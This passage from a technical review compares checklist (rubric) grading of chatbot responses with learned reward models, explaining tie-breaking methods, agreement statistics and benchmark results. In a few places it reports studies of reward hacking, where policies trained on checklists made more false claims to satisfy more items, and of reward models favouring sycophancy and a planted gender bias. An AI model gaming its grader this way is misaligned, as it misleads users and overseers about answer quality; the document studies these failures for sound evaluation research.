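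### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Sums of pass/fail items often produce ties. Zhou and Tan scored 100 preference pairs with two kinds of generated checklist. Fifteen pairs tied under the first kind and 14 under the second, even though the second weighted its items by importance. Tied responses give the policy nothing to learn from. Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), breaks many of these ties by taking into account which items a response passed as well as how many.

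The idea comes from exam design, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. RRT assumes that each response has one underlying quality, z. Each item j has a difficulty, b_j, and a discrimination, a_j, which is how sharply the item separates better responses from worse ones. The chance of passing is:

> P(pass item j) = Φ(a_j (z − b_j))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. In RRT, a response's score is the value of z that best fits its verdicts, given the assumption that most responses are near average, with z around 0.

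A third email declines the meeting and offers two dates, but apologises and runs to 120 words. Like the warm email, it passes two of the four items, so both score 0.50 under equal weights. If the items have equal discrimination, z has a starting spread of 1, and the difficulties are −2 for declining, −1 for the word limit, 0 for not apologising and 1 for the two dates, then RRT gives the plain email 1.07, the long email −0.22 and the warm email −0.30. The long email scores higher than the warm one because it passed the hardest item, which is surprising for a poor response, and failing an easier item doesn't quite cancel that advantage.

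This tie-break depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve used in the Bradley-Terry formula, the two emails would still tie, because the ranking would depend only on the total discrimination of the passed items. In Yazdani and colleagues' test with equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83% of the tied pairs on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts, while the logistic curve separated none. Breaking a tie is useful only if the resulting order is right, and these percentages don't measure how often it was.

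A network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the item, and training updates it with new verdicts on the current policy's responses. Its difficulty estimates are rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with observed difficulties, but they are good enough to reduce grading. RRT can use them to grade only the most informative items, which are those a response has an even chance of passing. Grading half the usual number of items cut judge requests by 49% on the medical and science datasets.

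The FollowBench figures offer some support for assuming a single quality. If a response's five constraints had been independent, with a 79% chance of passing each, only 31% of responses would have passed all five. The actual figure was 54%, so failures cluster in the same responses, although this may be because some prompts are harder than others. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from items with similar wording, which are a problem for weighted averages too, because a duplicated item counts twice.

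The assumption fits less well when meeting one item makes another harder to meet, as with warmth and brevity in the emails. RRT also can't account for anything the checklist leaves out. Passing an extra item always raises the score if the other verdicts stay the same, so no choice of difficulties would put the warm email above the plain one.

### Checklists learned from preference pairs

In all of these methods, a prompted general model writes the checklist. Some newer systems train the checklist writer on preference pairs.

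Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, start with pairs of responses in which the better one is already labelled. A language model sees the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes a checklist that explains the preference. The same model then judges the pair again using the checklist, and the team keeps the checklist only if the verdict matches the label. Finally, they train an eight-billion-parameter model to write similar checklists from the prompt alone, and a second one to use a checklist to pick the better of two responses without adding up scores.

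RLCF's candidate-based method also compares responses, and Zhou and Tan put it in the same category as OpenRubrics. But RLCF's candidates have no labels, so the checklist writer isn't told which response should win. OpenRubrics uses the label to decide which checklists to keep. If a labeller preferred the warm email, OpenRubrics would discard a checklist that favoured the plain one, even though the plain email followed the user's instructions more closely, and keep a checklist that rewarded acknowledging Dana's work.

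Some of those labels came from reward models. For its science and medical prompts, OpenRubrics ranked the responses with Athene-RM-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and paired the best with the worst. It then kept the checklists that reproduced the reward models' choices. If a checklist writer trained on them later agrees with Athene-RM-8B, the agreement is hardly independent evidence that either is right.

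Rubric-ARM, the system in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains a checklist writer and a judge in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns. The checklist writer earns a reward of 1 if its checklist leads the judge to pick the response labelled as better, and 0 if it doesn't. The judge earns the same reward, plus a bonus for addressing each item in the required format. The judge trains first in each round because the writer's early exploration would otherwise make training unstable. Rubric-ARM trains on the general-domain part of OpenRubrics, so its training data probably excludes the pairs that Athene-RM-8B ranked.

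The writer is rewarded when its checklist helps predict the label, whether or not the items are true, important or relevant. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained for nearly the same goal. If the labellers favoured long responses, both can learn to favour them. But a person can read, question and edit a checklist, and an item such as "provides extensive detail" is much easier to spot than the same bias spread across eight billion parameters.

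## How agreement between two graders is measured

Checklist scores and rewards are on unrelated scales, so measuring agreement means comparing how the two graders rank the same responses. Suppose a model writes five new drafts of the meeting email, and both the original four-item checklist and a reward model grade them. The scores are again invented.

| Draft | Checklist score | Reward | Rank by checklist | Rank by reward |
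|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | 0.50 | 1.2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.25 | −0.4 | 5 | 5 |

B and C take up second and third place on the checklist, so each gets the average rank of 2.5.

### Pairwise agreement and ties

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of response pairs that two graders order the same way. Five drafts make ten pairs. The graders agree on seven of them and disagree on two (A against B, and C against D). The checklist ties the remaining pair, B and C, which the reward model scores 1.7 points apart.

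Agreement is 78% if we leave out the tied pair (7 of 9), 75% if we count it as half an agreement, and 70% if we count it as a failure. The choice makes little difference with one tie in ten pairs, but coarse scores can produce many more ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the untied pairs, but agreement over all pairs was 55.2% when each tie counted as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

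Counting ties as failures can make a grader look worse than random guessing. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), InternLM2.5 20B scored responses on a five-point scale and gave the one GPT-4 preferred the higher score in 16.9% of pairs. It presumably gave both responses the same score in most of the other pairs.

A grader can tie two responses even if it would prefer one in a direct comparison. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two responses together and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of the same pairs. B and C each failed one checklist item, but the items may have been different, and a judge might easily choose between the two responses.

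### Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho

*Kendall's tau* turns the count of pairs into a number from −1 to 1. The simplest version subtracts disagreements from agreements and divides by the number of pairs, which gives 5/10, or 0.50. The version called *tau-b* adjusts for ties:

> tau-b = (agreements − disagreements) / sqrt(pairs grader 1 doesn't tie × pairs grader 2 doesn't tie)

For the five drafts, this is 5 / sqrt(9 × 10), or 0.53. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so a tau of 0.50 means the graders agree on 75% of pairs.

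*Spearman's rho* measures how closely the two graders' ranks follow a straight line. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed on ranks instead of scores. For the five drafts it is 0.67. A shortcut formula based on squared rank differences gives 0.675, because it is exact only when there are no ties. Rho is usually further from zero than tau on the same data, so a rho of 0.67 in one paper isn't evidence of closer agreement than a tau of 0.53 in another.

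Tau-b is better for comparing a coarse checklist with a continuous reward because it handles ties explicitly and relates easily to the number of pairs ordered correctly, which is what matters when picking the best of several samples. But it can't reach 1 if one grader ties pairs that the other separates. Even if the reward model had agreed on all nine untied pairs, tau-b would be only 0.95. If a checklist tied 60% of pairs, the maximum would be 0.63. Tau-b is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rate, and pairwise agreement on the untied pairs is also worth reporting.

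Five responses are also too few to measure agreement reliably. If the reward model had ordered them at random, it would still have agreed with the checklist on at least seven of the nine untied pairs one time in six. Researchers therefore average over many prompts. Landesberg had only four responses per prompt, but the average tau-b over 5,000 prompts was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.28.

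### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* is for labels, such as the yes/no verdicts on single checklist items. It asks how far two graders improve on the agreement they would reach by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. If two judges each pass 95% of items at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. If two judges with those same pass rates agree on 95% of items, kappa is only 0.47.

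The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa, depending on how evenly passes and fails are mixed. When Yazdani and colleagues had a judge repeat its own verdicts, the repeats agreed about 95% of the time and kappa averaged 0.87, which implies a chance agreement of roughly 60%. When nearly every item passes, chance agreement is higher, so a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Yazdani and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently.

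Kappa suits checklist items but not a reward, which would first have to be turned into labels. Suppose the checklist accepts drafts that score at least 0.50 and the reward model accepts drafts with a reward above 0. Both graders accept A to D and reject E, so kappa is 1. If we raise the thresholds to 0.75 and 1.0, the checklist accepts A, B and C while the reward model accepts A, B and D. Kappa drops to 0.17 although no score has changed.

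van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, use kappa for yes/no items and rho for the total scores. They were grading research papers, not chatbot responses, but the same division makes sense here. They found that the order of the totals often survived mistakes on single items, at least when they kept the items on which humans and models agreed well.

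### Pooling across prompts

Both graders' scores can run higher on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to quality. A single correlation across the responses to all prompts mixes these differences with differences in the quality of the responses.

Suppose a second prompt also has five responses. Its checklist is stricter, so their checklist scores are half those of A to E, and their rewards happen to be 5 points higher. Tau-b is 0.53 within each prompt, but it falls to −0.16 when all ten responses are pooled, because the second prompt's responses have higher rewards and mostly lower checklist scores. Pooling makes the graders seem to disagree, although their agreement on each prompt hasn't changed.

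*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined whether responses that satisfied more of a checklist also contained more false claims. It used responses to 200 prompts from eight checkpoints of a model in training. In the pooled data, higher checklist scores went with fewer false claims or showed no relation to them. Pooling hid the relation within each prompt because hard prompts had both lower checklist scores and more errors.

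To compare responses to the same prompt, the researchers subtracted each prompt's average from its checklist scores and false-claim counts, then correlated what was left. The correlation was now +0.18, so responses to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims when they satisfied more checklist items. The share of claims that were false barely changed with the checklist score (correlation −0.03), which suggests that the extra errors came from making more claims.

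This method removes differences between prompts but not other sources of correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared successive checkpoints, so any two quantities that both grew during training would correlate even if neither affected the other. A cleaner way to compare two graders would be to take several samples per prompt from one checkpoint, then either subtract each prompt's average or compute tau-b for each prompt and average the results.

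Pooling scores across prompts can also make agreement look better than it is. In Landesberg's data, the pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. When the judge picked the best of four responses, its picks improved on random choice by only 21% as much as perfect picks would have.

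Pairwise agreement mostly avoids this problem as long as both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If the data contains many easy pairs, the average can still be high despite poor performance on the close ones.

### Ranking models and ranking responses

A grader can rank whole models well while getting many individual comparisons wrong, as Athene-RM-8B's results on human preferences showed. The same can happen with judge models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared each of five judges with human votes on nine systems. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether assistants anticipate needs the user hasn't mentioned, compared three judges with one another.

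| Source | Agreement on single verdicts (kappa) | Agreement on model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* | 0.22 (median) | tau 0.17 to 0.89 |
| *ProactBench* | 0.35 to 0.46 | rho 0.64 to 0.89 |

Averaging explains most of the gap. If the random error in comparing two responses is ten times the true difference between two models, a single comparison is little better than a guess. Averaging over 1,000 prompts shrinks the error about 32-fold, to less than a third of the true difference, so the better model nearly always scores higher.

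A judge that is stricter with every model doesn't change their ranking. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three judges graded the same responses from 14 models. Swapping one judge for another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the order of the models nearly unchanged.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same model. A reward model that scores long responses too highly will overrate a verbose model however many prompts we use. The ranking alone may not reveal such a bias, particularly with few models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the two best judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the human voters did, and the worst ordered only 21, but random errors could have produced even the worst result.

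A grader that ranks systems well enough for a leaderboard may still be poor at choosing between two responses. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that graders ranked quite differently when tested on single responses than when tested on whole systems. Agreement within prompts is the more useful measure when choosing a grader for training or best-of-N, since neither use involves comparing averages over thousands of responses.

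### The range of responses

Correlations also depend on how much the responses differ in quality. Both graders put E last, so they agree on all four pairs that contain it. Of the other six pairs, they agree on three and disagree on two, and one is tied. Removing E, the one poor draft, lowers tau-b from 0.53 to 0.18 and rho from 0.67 to 0.32.

A pool that includes strong models, weak models and deliberately bad responses has many pairs that are easy to judge, whereas repeated samples from one model usually differ less. In Landesberg's test of direct comparisons, GPT-5's accuracy was 66.3% when the reference labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The test also included 500 pairs in which one response came from a model told to be unhelpful, and near-perfect accuracy on those pairs raised the overall result.

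A wide pool is a fair test for a grader that has to separate good models from bad ones. In GRPO, the grader compares samples from a single policy, so a correlation measured on a wide pool will probably overstate how well two graders agree in that setting.

### The noise ceiling

Even two graders that measure exactly the same quality will disagree if their scores are noisy. A grader's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. We can estimate it by having the grader measure the same responses twice, independently, and correlating the results. If the noise in one grader's scores is unrelated to the noise in the other's, then:

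> observed correlation = noise-free correlation × sqrt(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The noise-free correlation can't be higher than 1, so we shouldn't expect the observed correlation to exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This limit is the *noise ceiling*. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the ceiling is sqrt(0.54), or about 0.73, and an observed correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a noise-free correlation of about 0.75.

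The formula has worked well on human ratings of speech. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371 for a single rater and 0.979 for the consensus of 80 raters. From these reliabilities, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the consensus, and the measured correlation was 0.62. The measured value can exceed the prediction because the reliabilities are estimates.

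The ceiling doesn't hold if the graders share errors. For example, if a judge and a reward model both overrate long responses, the correlation between their scores can exceed it. The formula is for Pearson correlations, so it is only a rough guide to Spearman's rho and needs more care with Kendall's tau. Reliability also depends on the pool of responses, because the same amount of noise lowers it more when the responses are nearly equal in quality.

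Reliability also depends on what counts as measuring twice. Athene-RM-8B does no random sampling when it scores a response, so scoring the same text again should give practically the same number and a reliability close to 1. But a second reward model trained on new preference pairs would give somewhat different scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies models that rate images, accounts for this kind of variation by averaging the correlations between ten variants of a model. Outsiders can't do the same for Athene-RM-8B without its training data.

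### How reliable checklist scores are

The easiest way to test a checklist judge's consistency is to have it grade the same responses again. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) graded ten maths solutions ten times each, and the repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. This is an agreement rate on single items, not a correlation between scores, so it can't be used directly in the ceiling formula. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the same judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of items (kappa 0.76).

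High agreement on checklist items doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of responses. Yazdani and colleagues measured both agreement and ranking stability by having the judge repeat its verdicts. They also split each checklist into random halves and compared how the two halves ranked a group of responses from one policy. The table gives their results for the ordinary weighted score.

| Dataset | Repeated verdicts that agree | Pairs of responses that tie | Untied pairs that keep their order | Kendall's tau between random halves |
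|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 94.6% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 0.27 |
| Science | 95.0% | 13.3% | 70.6% | 0.22 |
| Rubrics as Rewards Science | 95.2% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 0.12 |

About 95% of verdicts stayed the same, but 22% to 36% of the untied pairs, depending on the dataset, became tied or reversed order. The scores in a pair are often so close that one changed verdict can tie or reverse them. On the Rubrics as Rewards Science data, only about a quarter of all pairs were untied and kept their order.

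The correlations between halves are even lower. On RubricBench, which uses human-written checklists, tau was 0.25. The halves contain different items, each with its own grading errors, and a response that does well on one half often does no better than average on the other.

These figures understate the reliability of the full checklist because each half has fewer items. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses for human ratings, corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves, the estimated reliability of the full checklist is 2r / (1 + r).

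The formula takes a Pearson correlation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the tau of 0.27 on the medical data would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.41, which gives a reliability of 0.58 for the full checklist. The checklist's correlation with a perfectly reliable reward model could then be at most about 0.76. The same steps on the Rubrics as Rewards Science data give a reliability of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.57. These estimates are rough, particularly for a dataset with so many ties, but they suggest that a moderate correlation between a checklist and a reward model may not be far below the highest possible value.

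Ties also seem to explain part of the low figure for that dataset. Yazdani and colleagues gave a prompt a correlation of zero if either half of the checklist gave every response the same score. Rubric Response Theory, their method for breaking ties, raised tau from 0.12 to 0.28 on that dataset but left it at 0.27, after rounding, on the medical data. The gain was 0.14 for the fifth of checklists whose halves agreed least and 0.01 for the fifth whose halves agreed most.

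Whether disagreement between the two halves of a checklist counts as noise depends on what the checklist is for. If the items are a sample of the many things that make a medical answer good, another sample would have served just as well, and the disagreement is noise. But the items for the meeting email are exactly what the user asked for. A draft can pass the item on offering two dates and fail the one on not apologising, and that disagreement doesn't make the checklist unreliable.

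Human graders also disagree with each other. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of business experts graded six models' responses to 413 executive tasks. Each expert marked a checklist written for the task and gave five general ratings from 1 to 5, which the paper calls a rubric. The correlation between two experts was 0.52 for the checklist scores and 0.29 for the average of the five ratings.

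Some of that difference may come from pooling, since the correlations seem to combine all the tasks. If one task's checklist is hard to satisfy, both experts will give low scores, which raises the correlation. Differences in how strict the experts are will lower the correlation between general ratings. When Arnal and colleagues compared how the experts ranked the responses, the checklist still did better, but by much less, with a tau of 0.43 compared with 0.35 for the ratings.

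If a single expert's reliability is 0.52 on the checklist and 0.29 on the ratings, a noise-free grader that measured the same quality would correlate with that expert at only 0.72 and 0.54, respectively. It would still agree with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. A judge model in the same study did this, with an average tau of 0.51 against individual experts' checklist rankings. A less noisy grader would produce this result. Arnal and colleagues call it an artefact of the judge exaggerating the gaps between strong and weak models, but exaggerating gaps doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can't raise tau unless it also breaks ties.

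## How closely the two rankings match on the same responses

How closely a checklist and a reward model agree depends heavily on which language model grades the checklist. In the most direct comparison so far, *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports values of Spearman's rho between the two from 0.37 to 0.91 on a single set of prompts. The comparison was a side check on the paper's main project, a method for adjusting a model's behaviour by changing the weights of a checklist.

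### A 329-item checklist and five reward models

The checklist comes from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long description of how they should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item measures how a response handles arguments for crossing a line that the constitution treats as absolute. The response scores 0 if it holds firm or if nobody made such an argument, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it crosses the line or comes close. Higher scores are worse, so this item needs a negative weight.

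The checklist is the same for every prompt, and many of its items never came up in the experiments, so the team used an active set of 89 items. Most of these qualified because their scores varied at least as much as those of a yes/no item answered yes 10% of the time.

Three language models took part: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one graded the items for its own set of responses. The same model then read the whole constitution and picked the response that fitted it best, then the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to about 800 such rankings per model, using the *Plackett-Luce* model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. At each step of a ranking:

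> P(response i is picked next) = exp(r_i) / sum of exp(r) over the responses still left

Here r is the weighted sum of a response's item scores. If four responses have totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the one with a total of 2 has a 64% chance of being picked first. Once it is picked, the one with a total of 1 has a 67% chance of being picked next. When only two are left, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

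Weights fitted this way can be positive for bad behaviours. Fitting to Gemma's rankings gave a positive weight to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. The team also fitted a *sign-constrained* version, in which good behaviours can't have negative weights and bad behaviours can't have positive ones. The only exceptions were two items about political argument. This version is closer to an ordinary checklist, because people writing a checklist wouldn't knowingly give points for bad behaviour.

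Five open reward models scored the same responses: three Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, and an older model from the OpenAssistant project based on DeBERTa-v3-large. The responses covered four kinds of prompt. The counts below are for Gemma and Qwen, and GPT-OSS had slightly fewer.

| Prompts | Responses | Per prompt | How the responses to one prompt differ |
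|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness-harmfulness | 799 | 4 | A harmful answer, a safer one, a toned-down rewrite and a refusal |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 5 | Each justifies a different rating, from 1 to 5, of the user's text |
| Discrimination | 400 | 2 | Each recommends a different job for the same person |
| Political | 1,800 | 9 | They argue the liberal and conservative sides to different degrees |

### The correlations

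The next table gives the results for the sign-constrained checklist on the helpfulness-harmfulness prompts. Each range covers the checklist's correlations with the different reward models. The last column converts rho into pairwise agreement, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide.

| Model that graded and ranked | Spearman's rho with the reward models | Approximate pairwise agreement |
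|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B | 0.69 to 0.91 | 75% to 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.37 to 0.50 | 63% to 67% |

The unconstrained weights gave similar results, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 for GPT-OSS. Forcing the weights to have sensible signs therefore didn't reduce agreement and may have increased it slightly.

The two ranges in the table don't overlap. Both rows used the same reward models and nearly identical prompts, and two of the four responses to each prompt came from an existing dataset. The gap therefore probably comes from GPT-OSS's item grades, its rankings, or both, but we can't tell which because the same model produced both. GPT-OSS may rank refusals unusually high, since it refused to write the toned-down responses until the team fine-tuned it on Gemma's. This is a guess, as Gaebler and colleagues don't give a cause.

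To judge whether a rho of 0.69 to 0.91 is high, we can compare it with the correlations between the reward models, which don't agree perfectly with each other either. The Gemma and Qwen checklists agreed with the reward models about as closely as the reward models agreed among themselves, but the GPT-OSS checklist agreed less closely. This comparison is rough because the five reward models are a mixed group. Three come from the same developers and differ mainly in size, so we would expect them to agree closely, while the OpenAssistant model is several years older than the Skywork ones.

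Agreement was lower on the sycophancy, discrimination and political prompts, and it varied with the base model. On these prompts, the checklist generally agreed less with the reward models than the Skywork and QRM models agreed with one another. The sign-constrained version showed the same pattern.

Part of the drop in agreement may come from the responses themselves. On the helpfulness-harmfulness prompts, they range from dangerous instructions to a flat refusal, and any grader trained on ordinary preferences will score those differently. A grader has much less basis for a ranking when two responses recommend different jobs for the same person, or when one piece of feedback argues for giving a poem 2 out of 5 and another argues for 3. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the Skywork and QRM models still agreed with each other more than the checklist agreed with them. Both models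 may measure some aspect of quality that the checklist misses, or they may share a bias.

The appendix gives the number of responses used in the correlations, but not whether the team pooled the prompts or computed rho for each prompt and averaged. Pooling could have raised or lowered the correlations. The discrimination prompts have only two responses each, so rho for a single prompt can only be 1 or −1 unless the responses are tied.

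### Differences from an ordinary checklist

Most developers who use checklists would do several things differently, and some of those differences probably raised the correlations.

The biggest caveat is that Gaebler and colleagues chose the weights to reproduce a language model judge's overall ranking, so the checklist score is partly a compressed version of that ranking. Reward models are also trained to predict overall preferences, so they have more in common with this checklist than with one whose weights were set by hand. The team also computed the correlations on the same responses it had used to fit the weights. This matters less because it fit the weights to the judge's rankings, not to the reward models' scores. Overfitting to quirks in those rankings could even have lowered the correlations.

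The 89 items use graded scales and fractional weights, so exact ties between responses are probably rare. Short yes/no checklists can produce far more ties, and ties lower the highest correlation a checklist can reach.

Gaebler and colleagues also deliberately varied the responses by adding instructions to produce particular properties, because repeated samples from one model often vary little. This wider variation means the correlations probably overstate how well the graders would agree on ordinary samples from one policy. The highest correlation, 0.91, is well above the rough ceiling of 0.76 for medical checklists, which came from such ordinary samples.

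Finally, each language model graded responses for its own training, whereas developers more often use a stronger judge. It isn't clear whether a stronger judge would agree more or less with the reward models, but the GPT-OSS results suggest that the choice of judge could affect agreement more than anything on the checklist.

Gaebler and colleagues warn against treating close agreement as the goal. Reward models trained on preference data can favour undesirable behaviour such as sycophancy, so a checklist that agrees with them more closely isn't necessarily better aligned. They take the correlations as reassurance that the checklist's rankings are plausible, but their main evidence is the behaviour of the trained models. Consistent with this warning, reward models in another of the paper's experiments largely picked up a gender bias that the team had planted in the labels.

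### Other evidence

No paper on arXiv appears to have scored the same responses with both a checklist and Athene-RM-8B. The closest substitute among the five reward models is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but style causes it to misjudge responses much less often, so its correlations may not hold for Athene-RM-8B.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, made a related comparison between checklist scores for the reasoning a model wrote before its answer and overall scores for the answer. They used a preference pair to write a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-4o gave both scores. Across several sizes of Qwen3, the Pearson correlation between the two scores was 0.46 to 0.50.

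This result is hard to compare with those for GPT-OSS. Using one judge for both scores should raise the correlation, because the judge's habits affect both, but scoring two different pieces of text should lower it. This comparison did not use a learned reward model, although the team used one later in training. They also found that checklist scores varied a lot among responses with similar overall scores, and treated this variation as useful information. Their training method subtracts the part of the checklist score that is predictable from the reward model's score and rewards only the rest.

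Developers can also design a checklist to agree with a reward model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to distil a reward model into a readable checklist. Agreement between the two mainly shows that the copying worked, as with the OpenRubrics checklists that had to reproduce reward models' choices.

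### What accuracy figures imply about agreement

Few papers compare the two rankings directly, but many report how often a grader picks the response that human labellers preferred. If a reward model matches the labels on a share p of response pairs and a checklist matches them on a share q of the same pairs, then p and q limit how often the two graders can agree.

Assume that each grader always picks one response. They agree on a pair when both match the label or when both miss it. Call the share on which both match x. The reward model alone is right on p − x of the pairs, and the checklist alone is right on q − x. Everything else is a shared miss, so:

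> both miss = 1 − p − q + x
>
> agreement = x + (1 − p − q + x) = 1 − p − q + 2x

The overlap x can't be larger than the smaller of p and q. It also can't be smaller than p + q − 1, or than zero if that is negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives:

> |p + q − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports average accuracies of about 0.90 for a Skywork reward model and about 0.87 for a checklist method. At those rates, the reward model gets 10 of 100 pairs wrong and the checklist gets 13 wrong. The two disagree on only three pairs if the checklist also misses all 10 that the reward model misses, and on 23 if they never miss the same pair, so their agreement could be anywhere from 77% to 97%.

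Now suppose the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.50. The graders make 15 and 50 errors per 100 pairs, so they disagree on 35 to 65 pairs. Agreement is therefore also between 35% and 65%.

| Accuracies | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.87 | 77% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.85 and 0.50 | 35% | 50% | 65% |

In the first case, the true figure is probably above 80%, because some pairs are hard for every grader and so their errors tend to overlap. Agreement in the second case is harder to guess. If a grader with 50% accuracy is choosing at random, agreement will be about 50%. But it might be following a consistent rule unrelated to the labels, and then agreement depends on how far the other grader follows the same rule.

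Athene-RM-8B comes close to the second case on the hard part of RM-Bench, where its accuracy was 51.4%. The labels there record correctness rather than human preference, but the bounds hold for any labels that mark one response as better. A checklist that got 85% of those pairs right would have to disagree with Athene-RM-8B on at least a third of them. The bounds are much looser on the Chatbot Arena votes, where Athene-RM-8B was right about 65% of the time. A checklist that was also right on 65% of those pairs could agree with it on anywhere from 30% to 100% of them.

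Breaking the accuracies down by benchmark can narrow the range. Suppose the averages of 0.90 and 0.87 come from two equally large benchmarks, with the reward model scoring 0.95 and 0.85 and the checklist 0.77 and 0.97. Agreement can't exceed 82% on the first benchmark or 88% on the second, so the overall maximum is 85% instead of 97%. The figures in *Support Vector Rubrics* are averages over three benchmarks, so 97% may be too high for those graders as well.

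If a paper counts a tie as an error, two graders can both be marked wrong on a pair without agreeing, because one tied the responses and the other picked the worse one. The bounds then apply only to pairs that neither grader ties. *Support Vector Rubrics* reduces the problem by showing its judge both responses and making it pick the better one on every item, though the result is still a tie if the items split evenly.

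The agreement rate also limits how far apart two graders' accuracies can be. If they agree on 90% of pairs, their accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. But both could be very accurate or both very poor.

Measuring agreement directly is more informative than either accuracy figure alone because it lets us calculate x, the share of pairs both graders get right. Suppose the reward model has an accuracy of 0.90, the checklist has an accuracy of 0.87, and they agree on 85% of pairs. Rearranging the formula gives x = (0.85 + 0.90 + 0.87 − 1) / 2, or 0.81. Both are right on 81% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. The reward model alone is right on 9% and the checklist alone on 6%. When the two agree, they match the human label 95% of the time. When they disagree, the reward model is right 60% of the time, which makes it only a slightly better choice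 than the checklist.

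## Which score matches human judgement, and on what kind of prompt

Which grader matches human labels better depends on the kind of prompt. Reward models do much better on safety, while checklists tend to do better on precise instructions, though part of that lead may come from how researchers scored the tests. On ordinary chat, the result depends heavily on who or what wrote the checklist.

### Checklist scores on RewardBench

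*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests its checklist scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark of response pairs. Here the judge model wrote each checklist from the prompt alone, without the sample responses that the training pipeline uses. The table compares the results with those of ArmoRM, which ranked 24th on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Checklist score |
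|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Chat Hard | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| Reasoning | 97.3% | 88.5% |
| **Average** | **90.4%** | **82.7%** |

Skywork-27B, which ranked fourth, beat the checklist on Chat Hard (89.9%), Safety (93.0%) and Reasoning (98.1%).

The safety category accounts for about half of the checklist's deficit against ArmoRM. Without it, ArmoRM averages 90.3% and the checklist 86.4%. The checklist probably does worse on safety because the better response to a dangerous request is often a refusal. Checklist items written from the request test whether the response did what the user wanted, so a refusal fails most of them. The paper acknowledges this weakness and doesn't offer checklist training as a substitute for safety training.

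The checklist's one win over ArmoRM, on Chat Hard, also makes sense. Some of the losing responses there answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. They can be fluent and well organised but miss what the user asked for, and checklist items taken from the real prompt should catch that.

### A checklist learned from preferences

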